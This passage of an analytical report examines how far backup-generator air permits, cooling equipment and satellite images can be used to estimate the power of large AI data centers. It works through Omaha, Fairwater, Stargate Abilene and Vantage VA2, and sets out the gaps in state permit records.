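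Most of the designs also predate the recent wave of very large AI clusters, since developers filed eight of the ten by 2022. The two newest, NorthTown and RB Inyokern, have ratios of 0.79 and 0.83, in line with the others. NorthTown's developer names AI among the intended uses, but the building is for tenants and its final mix of equipment is unknown.

### Design load and actual use

The stated loads are upper limits. CA3's 96 MW is the load with every server running at full capacity and the cooling at its maximum on the hottest day. The California Energy Commission expects the load to be lower most of the time. It also notes that the building may take years to fill, depending on when tenants sign leases.

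In the experience of NorthTown's developer, demand at a fully leased building reaches about 85 to 90% of the design load, because tenants don't use all the power they lease. DayZen therefore expects a fully leased NorthTown to reach around 88 MW, or 71% of its generator capacity. The 85 to 90% range is the developer's recollection of other sites, without meter data to support it. It is well above PJM's planning figure of 70%, although part of the difference may be that a utility's capacity figure includes a margin above the building's design load.

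The application also shows how much harder it is to estimate IT power from generator capacity. The main description gives 72 MW of IT power within the 97.3 MW total load, which is a peak PUE of 1.35 and makes IT power 58% of generator capacity. But a footnote gives a peak PUE of 1.55, based on 99 MW of total load and 64 MW of IT load. The footnote's figures may be left over from an earlier design. Applying its PUE to the 97.3 MW load would give 63 MW of IT power at NorthTown instead of 72 MW.

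The operating data in the CA3 report is about generators. The Bay Area's air regulator asked 45 of the 66 data centers in its territory how often they had used their generators for anything other than testing and maintenance between September 2019 and September 2020. Twenty reported such use. They had 288 generators with a combined capacity of 686.5 MW, which ran for about 1,877 engine-hours, an average of 6.5 hours each. Three-quarters of those hours came during the heat emergencies of August and September 2020. Without fuel use or electrical output, the hours don't show how much power the buildings were drawing.

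The Commission collects data on data centers' electricity consumption but keeps it confidential, according to Capital & Main. Outsiders therefore can't check the design loads in these files against the buildings' actual electricity use. During the 2024 debate on raising the ceiling, the bill's author, Senator David Cortese, rejected an amendment that would have made the Commission publish data centers' annual electricity use. He said load was not a good indicator for projecting the state's power needs.

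## Permits compared with satellite images of the same sites

Satellite images can show how much of a site has been built, which air permits and California's filings do not. Epoch AI combines the images with permits in a public database of large AI data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with 13 US sites. It now covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power.

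### How the database combines its sources

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then collect permits, company statements and sharper images of each site to estimate its power, computing capacity and cost.

Besides the generator list, air permit applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Satellite images show when construction took place. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer.

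Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it can't be used to check many of the permits behind Northern Virginia's totals.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, so the capacity of its cooling equipment is a clue to its power. At most modern AI sites this equipment stands beside the building or on the roof, where a satellite can see it. Epoch AI's researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then lead from cooling to power:

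IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. The researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere, unless they have better information about a site.

Their worked example is Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The researchers compared that with a permit document listing a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm). By an industry convention, every 3 gpm carries away 4,396 watts of heat:

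144,480 gpm ÷ 3 gpm × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results are within 1% of each other, but they don't seem to cover the same equipment. *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator (NDEE), lists a total flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for fourteen towers in two buildings. The seven towers at one building would handle half of that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW of heat.

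Either the model overestimated the building's cooling capacity by a factor of two, or its 210.5 MW is the total for both buildings. The second is more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, so 106 MW of cooling per building implies an overhead of 1.34, while 210.5 MW implies an implausible 2.7.

At a peak PUE of 1.2, 79 MW of IT power means 95 MW of facility power. That is less than the 106 MW of cooling capacity, perhaps because one of the seven towers is a spare. The other six would remove 91 MW of heat.

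The permit's flow figure is also an indirect measure of cooling. NDEE uses it to calculate how much particle pollution escapes in droplets from the cooling towers. The fact sheet gives no temperatures, so the conversion to megawatts assumes that the water cools by about 10°F on each pass.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW.

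The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, such as estimates from the number of chips. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it could be less accurate at a new site. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it.

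Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they considered unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned the equipment was air-cooled. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first estimate.

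The mistake is understandable because the fans look alike from above. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each twenty feet (6.1 meters) across, which blow air over fins in a sealed water loop. Omaha's fans are nearly as wide, but its towers also evaporate water, which removes much more heat per fan. Omaha's permitted water flow is equivalent to about 7.6 MW per fan, while the current estimate for Fairwater is equivalent to about 2.1 MW of IT power per fan.

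These fan figures also help explain the Omaha discrepancy. At 7.6 MW each, Fairwater's 172 fans would total 1.3 GW, or about 1.6 GW after adjusting for their larger area, which is close to the mistaken 1.5 GW. If the model really assigned 210.5 MW to fourteen fans, its estimate for Fairwater would have been at least 2.6 GW.

### Counting generators from above

Backup generators are easier to recognize in satellite images than cooling equipment. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization, says the generators look like pale, narrow containers in evenly spaced rows along the main building and, unlike cooling units, have no visible fans. FAS considers images with 50-centimeter pixels sharp enough to identify such features.

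An image doesn't show a generator's rating, which has to come from the permit. The two sources together give a figure that neither can give alone:

installed generator capacity = generators counted in images × rating in the permit

Counting generators in satellite images could help settle whether Microsoft built the last fifteen on Boydton's list, and could improve the estimate of unconnected sites and phases in Northern Virginia.

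A series of images also shows roughly when the generators arrived. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, on a site in Iowa, and the Omaha and Fairwater pages give these dates:

| Building | What the image showed | Estimated or announced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs, Building 1 | All generators installed by the end of August 2024 | November 2024 |
| Fairwater, Building 1 | Generators apparently complete in September 2025 | April 2026 |
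| Omaha, Building 3 | All generators in place but installation unfinished in October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Council Bluffs, Building 3 | All 34 generators installed in January 2026 | By July 2026 |

The generators were in place roughly three to eight months before the buildings opened. A generator count is therefore better evidence of the capacity a building will soon have than of the power it is drawing. Most of the opening dates are estimates, which the researchers sometimes infer from the equipment. Fairwater's opening date is more reliable because Microsoft announced it.

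Satellite images can also show where generators have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* describes a July 2026 image of Lake Mariner, in Barker, New York, where workers were still installing a row of generators at the second building and none were visible at the third. A permit covering all three buildings would have been the same before and after the generators were installed.

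### Permitted and installed generators in Omaha

No published study seems to have compared permits with counts of backup generators in satellite images across many sites. Omaha is a good place to try this because the state's files separate what Google is permitted to build from what it has installed. The permits are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.

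NDEE permitted 176 large generators in March 2023. The draft operating permit from August 2025, which includes only installed equipment, lists 81 of them. In July 2026 NDEE's successor, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, proposed to permit more generators (*Westwood Solutions LLC*).

| Record | Type 1 | Type 2 | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit, March 2023 | 136 | 40 | 450 MW |
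| Installed, August 2025 | 67 | 14 | 210 MW |
| Proposed addition, July 2026 | 72 | 4 | 200 MW |

(The table omits a few small engines.)

The capacities are estimates because the fact sheet rates the engines by the heat in their fuel, not by electrical output. A typical Type 1 engine takes in 25.5 million BTU an hour, or 7.5 MW of heat, which is nearly three times its electrical output because the engine loses most of the heat. The fact sheet also gives fuel use at full load, 186 gallons an hour for a typical Type 1 and 150 for a Type 2. At the 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour found at Boydton, those rates imply electrical outputs of about 2.7 and 2.1 MW.

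Multiplying the 210 MW of installed generators by California's median load ratio of 0.79 gives a facility power of about 166 MW. Epoch AI estimates 158 MW of IT power for the first two buildings, which gives a facility power of 190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. The two results differ by about 13%, well within the error of the cooling model. Applying the same ratio to the 2023 construction permit would have given about 350 MW, nearly twice the site's power at the time.

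In the Omaha permit files, the first building's Type 1 generators are numbered B1G1 to B1G34, which suggests 34 per building. Epoch AI also reports 34 generators at the third Council Bluffs building, which has the same number of cooling towers and the same estimated power as each of the first three Omaha buildings. Google seems to be repeating a design. Each Omaha building also has seven Type 2 generators, so a count of 34 there would miss some of the capacity.

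The two sources agree less well on timing. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's second building opened in November 2024, partly because the equipment around it looked complete, but NDEE lists sixteen of the building's 33 Type 1 generators as installed in 2025. Google may have opened the building with only some of its backup generators, or the estimated date may be a few months early. NDEE may also use "installation" to mean the date a generator was ready to run.

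Those sixteen generators also have a fuel input of 26.7 million BTU an hour, about 5% more than the construction permit specified. Google reported the change to the regulator in April 2024. Counting the generators in satellite images would not have revealed it.

### A second view from the Federation of American Scientists

FAS tested satellite tracking on two sites. The test isn't a fully independent check on Epoch AI's work, because the report's author helped analyze images for Epoch's database.

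One of the sites was xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where gas turbines supplied the main power. According to FAS, the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The county approved 15 permanent turbines that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials had maintained that the turbines needed no permit, despite longstanding EPA policy that they did. The turbine count was useful regardless of how many the law allowed.

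Satellites can also measure pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite measurements of the power plant for Colossus 2 showed about 19 times the NOx emissions implied by the plant's permit for 41 turbines.

FAS also looked at the electrical substations at Colossus. The local utility had given one substation's planned capacity as 150 MW, and the image showed another of similar size, so FAS inferred that the second could supply about the same. The utility's plans for 300 MW in total supported this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the correct figure but is too wide to reveal a modest misstatement of capacity.

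The other site was a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Satellite images are well suited to checking this kind of statement because it concerns something visible on a particular date.

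According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. FAS agrees that the images don't show the chips, but thinks the visible equipment is enough for broad estimates of capacity.

### Where each source fails

Permits go out of date when developers change their plans. In November 2025, Epoch AI used permit applications and construction progress to forecast that the whole Fairwater site would be running by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, an estimate it described as more speculative than most. By May 2026, images showed workers had regraded part of the land for a new nine-building design, and Epoch AI now expects the site to be complete in May 2028.

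Images are less useful for planned buildings. Epoch AI expects five buildings at Omaha because workers have cleared enough land for them. If Google keeps installing 34 Type 1 generators per building, the 2023 permit and the proposed addition would cover six buildings. Clouds can also hide equipment, and recent high-resolution pictures are expensive, so months can pass between useful images.

Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them. One such site is New Carlisle, Indiana, which at 1,037 MW of IT power is the largest in the database. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses roofs and generators to judge when buildings are ready. In February 2026, it treated Buildings 12–16 as unlikely to be operating because a few generators looked incomplete.

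The planned capacity at New Carlisle comes from an air permit filed in May 2026, which suggests 2.3 GW of facility power for the whole site. The estimates for the existing buildings also rely partly on an air permit application and the specifications of a generator named in it, so checking the database's figure for New Carlisle against those permits would be partly circular. A statement from the head of Amazon's cloud business provides a better check. In October 2025, he said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which Epoch AI found consistent with its estimate for the first seven buildings.

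## AI sites whose generators do not match their load

At most data centers, the backup generators can carry the whole building, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. At such a site, the usual load ratio gives an estimate that is much too low. Many developers also now plan gas-fired power plants beside their data centers, and anyone who mistakes those engines for backup will probably overestimate the load.

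### Why an operator might back up only part of a site

AI training tolerates a power cut better than most computing does. A training program regularly saves the model's state in a file called a checkpoint, and it can resume from the latest one when the power returns. If it saves every hour, a cut sets training back by half an hour on average, plus the time needed to restart. But when a server answering users' questions loses power, the users lose the service unless another site takes over.

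There is little direct evidence that operators size their generators on this basis. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says operators can shift many AI workloads to another time or place in response to prices. This is only indirect support, because a blackout comes without notice. Training may also be a small part of AI load, since Berkeley Lab expects it to use about a fifth of AI server power in 2030. Checkpoints therefore explain partial backup better at a campus built for training than across the industry.

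Every large data center already has batteries in its uninterruptible power supply to cover short outages. E Source's *What technologies are competing to solve the power challenges* suggests that much larger batteries outside the building could provide some of the backup power. A drawing in the Texas permit file for OpenAI's Abilene campus reserves space for a future battery unit. Batteries have no exhaust, so an air permit's equipment list doesn't include them. They are a poor substitute for generators in a long outage, because powering a 147 MW building for a day would take more than 3,500 megawatt-hours of storage.

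Generators also cost money and take time to obtain, although the best available figures are for gas turbines. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* (Cleanview) that Crusoe, which develops the Abilene campus, agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold one. Crusoe had already "bought all the turbines we can get". The price is about $1 million per megawatt. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million per megawatt each year, so a turbine costs roughly five weeks of revenue. An operator that opened three months late because it was waiting for generators would lose more than twice that. If diesel generators are similar, delay is a stronger reason than price for doing without some of them.

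Air permits may discourage full backup too. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* identifies 38 Texas data centers that have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. More than half reported estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just below the thresholds for stricter review. One, a Vantage site near San Antonio, is permitted to emit 99.8 tons a year, and its threshold is 100. To stay below the threshold, an operator in that position can add more generators only by running generators for fewer hours or buying cleaner ones.

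### Stargate Abilene

The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The state's files call it the Longhorn Data Center. Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, a set of filings by Crusoe's environmental consultant, lists the equipment:

| Equipment | Number | MW each | Total MW | Expected maximum hours per year, each |
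|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar C175 diesel | 6 | 3 | 18 | 100 or 150 |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel | 9 | 2 | 18 | 100 or 150 |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel | 16 | 3 | 48 | 150 |
| Baudouin diesel | 28 | 2.8 | 78.4 | 150 |
| **All diesel generators** | **62** | | **169.9** | |
| Solar Titan 350 gas turbine | 5 | 38 | 190 | 8,760 |
| GE LM2500 gas turbine | 5 | 34.1 | 170.5 | 8,760 |
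| **All gas turbines** | **10** | | **360.5** | |

The site's load is unusually well documented. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some are based on direct reports of the site's capacity, and others on its cooling equipment or its chips. Epoch considers 147 MW the most trustworthy figure, which would put the eight-building campus at about 1,176 MW. That agrees with the developers' promotional material from May 2025, quoted by Floodlight, which said they had contracts to secure 1.2 GW.

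California's median load ratio of 0.79 would have predicted far less:

169.9 MW of diesel generators × 0.79 ≈ 134 MW

8 buildings × 147 MW = 1,176 MW

The prediction is about a ninth of the estimated load. Even the lowest of the six estimates would put the campus at 1,112 MW, so the prediction is far too low whichever estimate is used. Backing up the whole campus at the usual ratio would take about 1,490 MW of generators, or about 540 machines of Abilene's average size instead of 62.

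The 134 MW happens to be close to Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW for a single building. Anyone who mistook that figure for the whole site's capacity would conclude that the permit confirmed it.

The backup looks partial whether the diesel permit covers the whole site or only an early phase, unless the developers hold a separate permit for more generators. Crusoe started with two buildings, which would draw about 294 MW, and the 62 generators could carry at most 58% of that. Floodlight still counted 62 generators in 2026, and the developers' pending expansion application would add only 18. At the current average size, all 80 would have a capacity of about 219 MW, or 19% of the eight buildings' load.

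Some of the diesels may not serve the buildings. The drawing in the permit file shows that the gas plant has "black start" generators, which supply the power to start a turbine when no other source is available. If these are among the 62 diesels, the buildings have less than 170 MW of diesel backup.

The gas turbines are a much better match for the first two buildings. According to the drawing, which dates from December 2024, the GE turbines feed Building 1 and the Titans feed Building 2:

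| Building | Turbines | Turbine capacity (MW) | Estimated facility power (MW) | Load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × GE LM2500 | 170.5 | 147 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 5 × Titan 350 | 190 | 147 | 0.77 |
| **Both** | **10** | **360.5** | **294** | **0.82** |

The combined ratio of 0.82 is within the range of 0.72 to 0.84 found at nine of the ten California sites. If one Titan failed, the other four could still supply 152 MW. Crusoe seems to have sized the turbines for two buildings, with about the same margin that other developers leave in their backup. The drawing shows six turbines of each type, one more of each than the application lists, so the margin may once have been larger.

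This agreement is not entirely independent, because Epoch AI includes the turbines in its evidence for the site's power. The top of its range, 190 MW, equals the combined rating of the five Titans. If one of the six estimates is that sum, it counts the spare turbine as load, which would be a good reason to prefer a lower figure.

The turbines and diesels together total 530 MW, only 45% of the campus's estimated load. The other six buildings must depend mainly on the grid.

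### Turbines described as backup

Accounts differ on whether Abilene's turbines are for backup. The permit application describes them as providing "primary and backup power", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. Crusoe told Floodlight that they will be used only for backup. Global Energy Monitor's database entry *Longhorn Data Center power station* classifies them as not for emergency or backup use.

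These accounts could describe different periods. Thomas writes that the turbines let the site begin large training runs before its grid connection was complete, and Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once that connection is live. Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026 show one of the ten turbines running. It could have been powering servers or undergoing a test.

The permit covers all of these uses because it allows 8,760 hours of operation, which is every hour of the year. An operator with that permission can switch a turbine between main and backup power without a new permit, and the equipment list would stay the same.

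Purchase orders don't establish a site's generating capacity either. Cleanview's page on Abilene lists up to 29 GE turbines, or about 1,000 MW, because Crusoe ordered 10 in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. The permit covers only five turbines of that type. Thomas says the additional turbines could go to Abilene or to other sites.

The pending expansion would add 41 turbines as well as the 18 generators. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Environmental Integrity Project, gives the expansion's capacity as 1,398 MW, equal to 41 GE turbines of 34.1 MW each. With the ten existing turbines, the site would have 1,759 MW of gas capacity, more than the estimated load of all eight buildings. The developers may intend the new turbines for buildings that don't exist yet, so their capacity can't be used to estimate the present campus's load.

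### Gas plants planned as main power

Bird and colleagues found 74 gas-fired plants planned for US data centers, totaling 143 GW. They counted only plants of at least 100 MW that would supply some electricity directly to a data center instead of through the grid. Thirty-two of the plants would be in Texas. Thomas counted 59 data centers with about 90 GW. The two counts are not independent, because Bird and colleagues used Cleanview's data along with news reports, company announcements and other trackers.

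Thomas found only about 2 GW of this capacity operating in mid-2026, most of it at xAI's Colossus sites near Memphis. Another 32 GW had permits, and 60% of the total had only been announced or was in early planning. Bird and colleagues report that 43 projects had not applied for an air permit by April 30, 2026, while 24 had final approval. For projects without permit records, they calculated emissions from the announced capacity, so those figures are not independent evidence of a plant's size.

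Business Insider's database implies a national total of about 102 GW of generators at data centers. Mistakenly adding the permitted plants' 32 GW of main power would inflate that total by almost a third.

According to Bird and colleagues, the emissions in gas plant permits don't include the data center's own backup generators in the overwhelming majority of cases. A separate diesel permit may exist, possibly in another company's name. Someone who finds only the gas plant's file would know the size of the main supply and nothing about the backup.

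Engine size is a poor way to tell the two apart. Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the Largest Power Project* describes a permit for 206 gas generators at a data center outside San Antonio, which Texas regulators granted about three weeks after the application. The generators total 519 MW and average 2.52 MW each, nearly the same as the 2.50 MW average for permitted generators in Loudoun County, Virginia.

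Some main-power units are much smaller than a typical backup diesel. According to Thomas, Meta's data center in El Paso will have 813 gas generators of 450 kW each, or 366 MW in total, and for the first five years they will supply only the data center. An estimate based only on the number of generators, assuming 2.5 MW each as is reasonable for diesels, would be 2,033 MW, more than five times too high.

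### Vantage's turbines in Loudoun County

One permit covers both main and backup power at Vantage's VA2 data center in Sterling, Virginia. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026) lists 40 emergency diesel generators, two black-start diesels and eight gas turbines. The turbines began normal operation in April 2024 and are the site's primary power source.

The estimate of facility power depends on which machines one counts:

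| Machines counted | Capacity (MW) | Capacity × 0.79 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 247.5 | 196 |
| 8 gas turbines (16.5 MW each) | 132 | 104 |
| 40 emergency diesels (2.75 MW each) | 110 | 87 |

The 196 MW figure is wrong because it counts two separate power supplies for the same servers. While the site runs on its turbines, it can't sustain a draw above their 132 MW. The 87 MW figure applies the load ratio only to emergency generators, as intended.

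The turbines' running hours provide a rough check on the diesel estimate of 87 MW for facility power. In 2025 the turbines ran for a total of 47,768 hours, including periods when their emission controls weren't working fully. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 5.5 turbines running at once, which would have supplied about 90 MW at full output. The actual average was probably lower, because a site without a grid connection needs spare capacity to follow changes in its load. The diesel estimate is therefore plausible, but the running hours don't confirm it.

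The diesels' emissions suggest that they ran for more than routine testing. They emitted 17.7 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2025. At DEQ's Tier 2 rate of 18 pounds per megawatt-hour, that equals about 17 hours at full load for each of the 42 engines. Virginia operators told JLARC that testing usually takes 3 to 10 hours a year, so Vantage's generators may also have run when turbines failed.

VA2 has a minor source permit, even though its turbines ran for most of the year. Their exhaust controls cut nitrogen oxides enough for the entire site to have a limit of 95 tons a year, below the region's 100-ton threshold. A minor source permit therefore doesn't mean that a site has only backup generators.

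If DEQ's total of 13.6 GW for Loudoun County includes VA2's turbines, they make up 1% of it. The error therefore has little effect on the county total, but it is large in an estimate for this one building.

Vantage plans to shut down the turbines and take its main power from the grid as soon as Dominion upgrades its transmission lines. Unless Vantage then has the permit amended, its equipment list will still include 132 MW of turbines that no longer supply the site.

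### How to tell backup from main power

The permitted hours are the best clue. They differ between the two uses by a factor of 50 or more:

| Equipment | Fuel | Hours per year for each machine | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Boydton | Diesel | About 57 at full load, permitted | Backup |
| Abilene diesels | Diesel | 100 or 150, expected maximum | Backup |
| Abilene turbines | Natural gas | 8,760, expected maximum | Main power, backup or both |
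| Vantage VA2 diesels | Diesel | Emergencies and testing only | Backup |
| Vantage VA2 turbines | Natural gas | About 5,970, actual in 2025 | Main power |

A limit of 100 or 150 hours makes it practically impossible to use a generator as main power. Abilene shows that a generator permitted to run all year isn't necessarily main power, because the operator doesn't have to run it that much. Establishing how a generator with no hourly limit is used requires actual running hours or fuel records.

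A generator's fuel is also a clue to its purpose. A large diesel engine at a data center is almost always for backup or black start, but a natural gas engine may supply either backup or primary power. Microsoft's *Abbreviated Application for Title V Operating Permit*, for a complex in San Antonio, is an easy case because it lists 73 diesel emergency generators and no gas plant.

When a permit doesn't clearly state the operating hours, the engine type can help distinguish main power from backup. Turbines usually supply main power, at least until a grid connection is ready. Piston engines are harder to classify because they include both backup diesels and many gas generators. VoltaGrid's permit application for a plant near Abilene, separate from Crusoe's, describes "four-stroke lean burn" gas engines that will power a nearby data center campus. It also includes diesel generators, but only for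 black start. Estimating the campus's load as if those diesels were its backup would give a meaninglessly small figure.

Exhaust controls are a less reliable clue. Abilene's turbines have catalytic systems to remove nitrogen oxides, as expected of machines permitted to run all year. But 53 of its 62 diesels are the cleaner Tier 4 type, and they are still limited to the short hours of emergency generators.

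The two groups of generators set different limits on the site's load. Emergency generators, excluding black-start units, indicate how much load the operator has chosen to back up. At a conventional data center that is the whole facility, but at a large AI site it is safer to treat it as a minimum for the total load. Main-power units set a maximum only while the site has no grid connection. For VA2, these limits put facility power between about 87 and 132 MW. For Abilene, the diesels give a minimum of about 134 MW, but the turbines give no maximum because the campus also draws on the grid.

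The same caution applies to Floodlight's total for Texas. The 38 data centers have more than 2,100 diesel generators, or about 5.3 GW at 2.5 MW each, which the usual ratio would convert to 4.1 GW of facility power. Abilene alone would make this estimate about 1 GW too low, and any other partly backed-up site in the group would add to the shortfall. Epoch AI doesn't say how many sites have partial backup, so there is no general correction. Each very large AI site has to be checked separately against cooling equipment, chip counts or power contracts.

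## What the permit record leaves out

Estimating a site's power from its generator permit works only if the permit exists, the public can read it, and it matches the installed equipment. Exemptions, redactions and unpermitted engines make a site look too small or leave it out of the record, while permits for generators that were never installed make it look too large.

### Rules that differ by state

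The Clean Air Act requires states to regulate small pollution sources, but it does not require an individual permit for each one. As EPA explains in its July 2026 proposal, a state can instead use a general permit or a permit by rule, which sets the same conditions for a whole category of equipment. What an outsider can learn about a data center's generators therefore depends on the state.

Virginia exempts only small installations. Under the Virginia State Air Pollution Control Board's *Permits for Stationary Sources* (2025), emergency diesel generators need no permit if the generators in one application total less than 1,125 kW. A new site is also exempt if its uncontrolled emissions stay below certain limits. For data centers, the limit that matters is usually nitrogen oxides, set at 40 tons a year for a new site and 10 tons for an addition to an existing one.

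These limits can be converted to approximate capacities. At DEQ's Tier 2 rate of 18 pounds per megawatt-hour and EPA's 500 hours a year, each megawatt of generators emits 4.5 tons:

40 tons ÷ 4.5 tons per MW ≈ 9 MW

10 tons ÷ 4.5 tons per MW ≈ 2.2 MW

On those assumptions, a data center with less than about 9 MW of backup can be absent from Virginia's record, and the record can understate a larger site by about one generator. The effect on state totals is slight, because JLARC found an average of 54 permitted generators per site, or about 135 MW at 2.5 MW each.

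The gap is much wider in Texas, where the permit by rule for emergency engines requires no registration or fee, according to TCEQ's *Air PBR 106.511*. Owners keep their compliance records at the site and show them to inspectors on request. A data center that relies only on this rule may therefore have no public list of its generators or their ratings.

Large sites can meet the conditions for a permit by rule. The Texas Administrative Code's *Portable and Emergency Engines and Turbines* limits running time to 10% of the normal schedule of the equipment the engines stand in for, or 876 hours a year if that equipment runs around the clock. Another section of the code caps a site's total nitrogen oxide emissions from facilities permitted by rule at 250 tons a year, unless some of the site's equipment has been through public notice. At the Tier 2 rate, 150 MW of generators could run at full load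 for about 185 hours before reaching that cap. Hester (2026) writes in *The Great Power Secession* that diesel arrays of more than 150 MW at a single site could qualify without individual public notice or a hearing.

Being "permitted by rule" is close to being exempt. TCEQ's *Outdated Exemption List, Subchapter W* (1997) has almost the same text as the rule, including the 10% limit, but calls the engines "exempt".

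Some Texas developers file equipment lists anyway. Crusoe's consultant gave the state a rating for each of Abilene's 62 diesels, and Floodlight found more than 2,100 diesel generators in the files of 38 data centers. Any such total is a minimum, because nobody knows how many generators are unregistered. Other records can help identify the missing sites. Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* describes a working list of data centers that have air permits or have qualified for the state's sales tax exemption.

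A Texas permit can also understate a site's power capacity if the project grows after the state issues the permit. In a July 2026 legal notice, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) describes two Vantage projects that began as small data centers with about 32 and 48 MW of IT power. The group alleges that the developers obtained minor permits for them without public notice, then expanded the plans piece by piece.

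According to Oklahoma DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, "permit exempt" facilities need no permit, pay no annual fee and file no annual emission inventory. A data center in that class would be missing from both the permit record and the emission inventory.

In California, a site can have an air permit and still be absent from the state's more detailed files. BAAQMD (2026) evaluated an Amazon project in Gilroy with a peak load of 49 MW, just below the 50 MW at which the California Energy Commission's review starts. The absence matters little here because the air agency's evaluation gives both the load and the generators. The project includes 25 generators of 2.5 MW each and two small ones, for a total of 63.3 MW and a load ratio of 0.77. But the large generators serve only the first of two buildings. If the 49 MW covers both, the ratio will fall when Amazon adds generators for the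 second.

Oregon's permits can be as detailed as Virginia's. For an investigation by the public broadcaster OPB into 14 Amazon data centers along the Columbia River, Ehrlich used the permits to list every generator and add up the capacity (*How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, 2026). The permits limit pollution from routine maintenance, when each generator runs about 12 hours a year, but they don't show how much pollution a long outage would cause. Oregon DEQ (2026) confirms that it doesn't regulate emergency generator use at sites below the major-source threshold, although their total emissions must stay under 100 tons a year.

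Without the equipment list, anyone who assumed EPA's 500 hours of operation when the limit covers 12 hours of maintenance would estimate about one-fortieth of the actual capacity.

OPB's low estimate was that a blackout at all 14 sites would release about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. At 18 pounds per megawatt-hour, that corresponds to about 1,000 MW of output, or about 70 MW per site. Ehrlich left out the cleaner Tier 4 generators at four of the sites, so the full backup load at those sites would be higher. Amazon said its own numbers were significantly lower than those in an early version of the estimate, but did not explain why. Ehrlich then found and corrected an error, and Amazon did not challenge the final calculation.

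### Redacted ratings and "emission data"

Business Insider's investigation found 19 permits in 10 states with generator capacity partly or fully redacted, 12 of them Google's. Capacity totals therefore omit the fully redacted sites and undercount the partly redacted ones. Nineteen is a small number in a database of well over a thousand sites, but Google's sites are often large.

Google asked Oregon to withhold the list and capacity of the generators at its data centers in The Dalles as a trade secret. According to Ehrlich, the state agency agreed, even though Amazon's lists were public. Similar information is available for Google sites in other states. Nebraska's files on the Omaha site give the number of generators and their fuel use. *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (Green, 2026) reports that Indiana approved 140 more generators for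 a Google site in Fort Wayne, bringing the total to more than 175.

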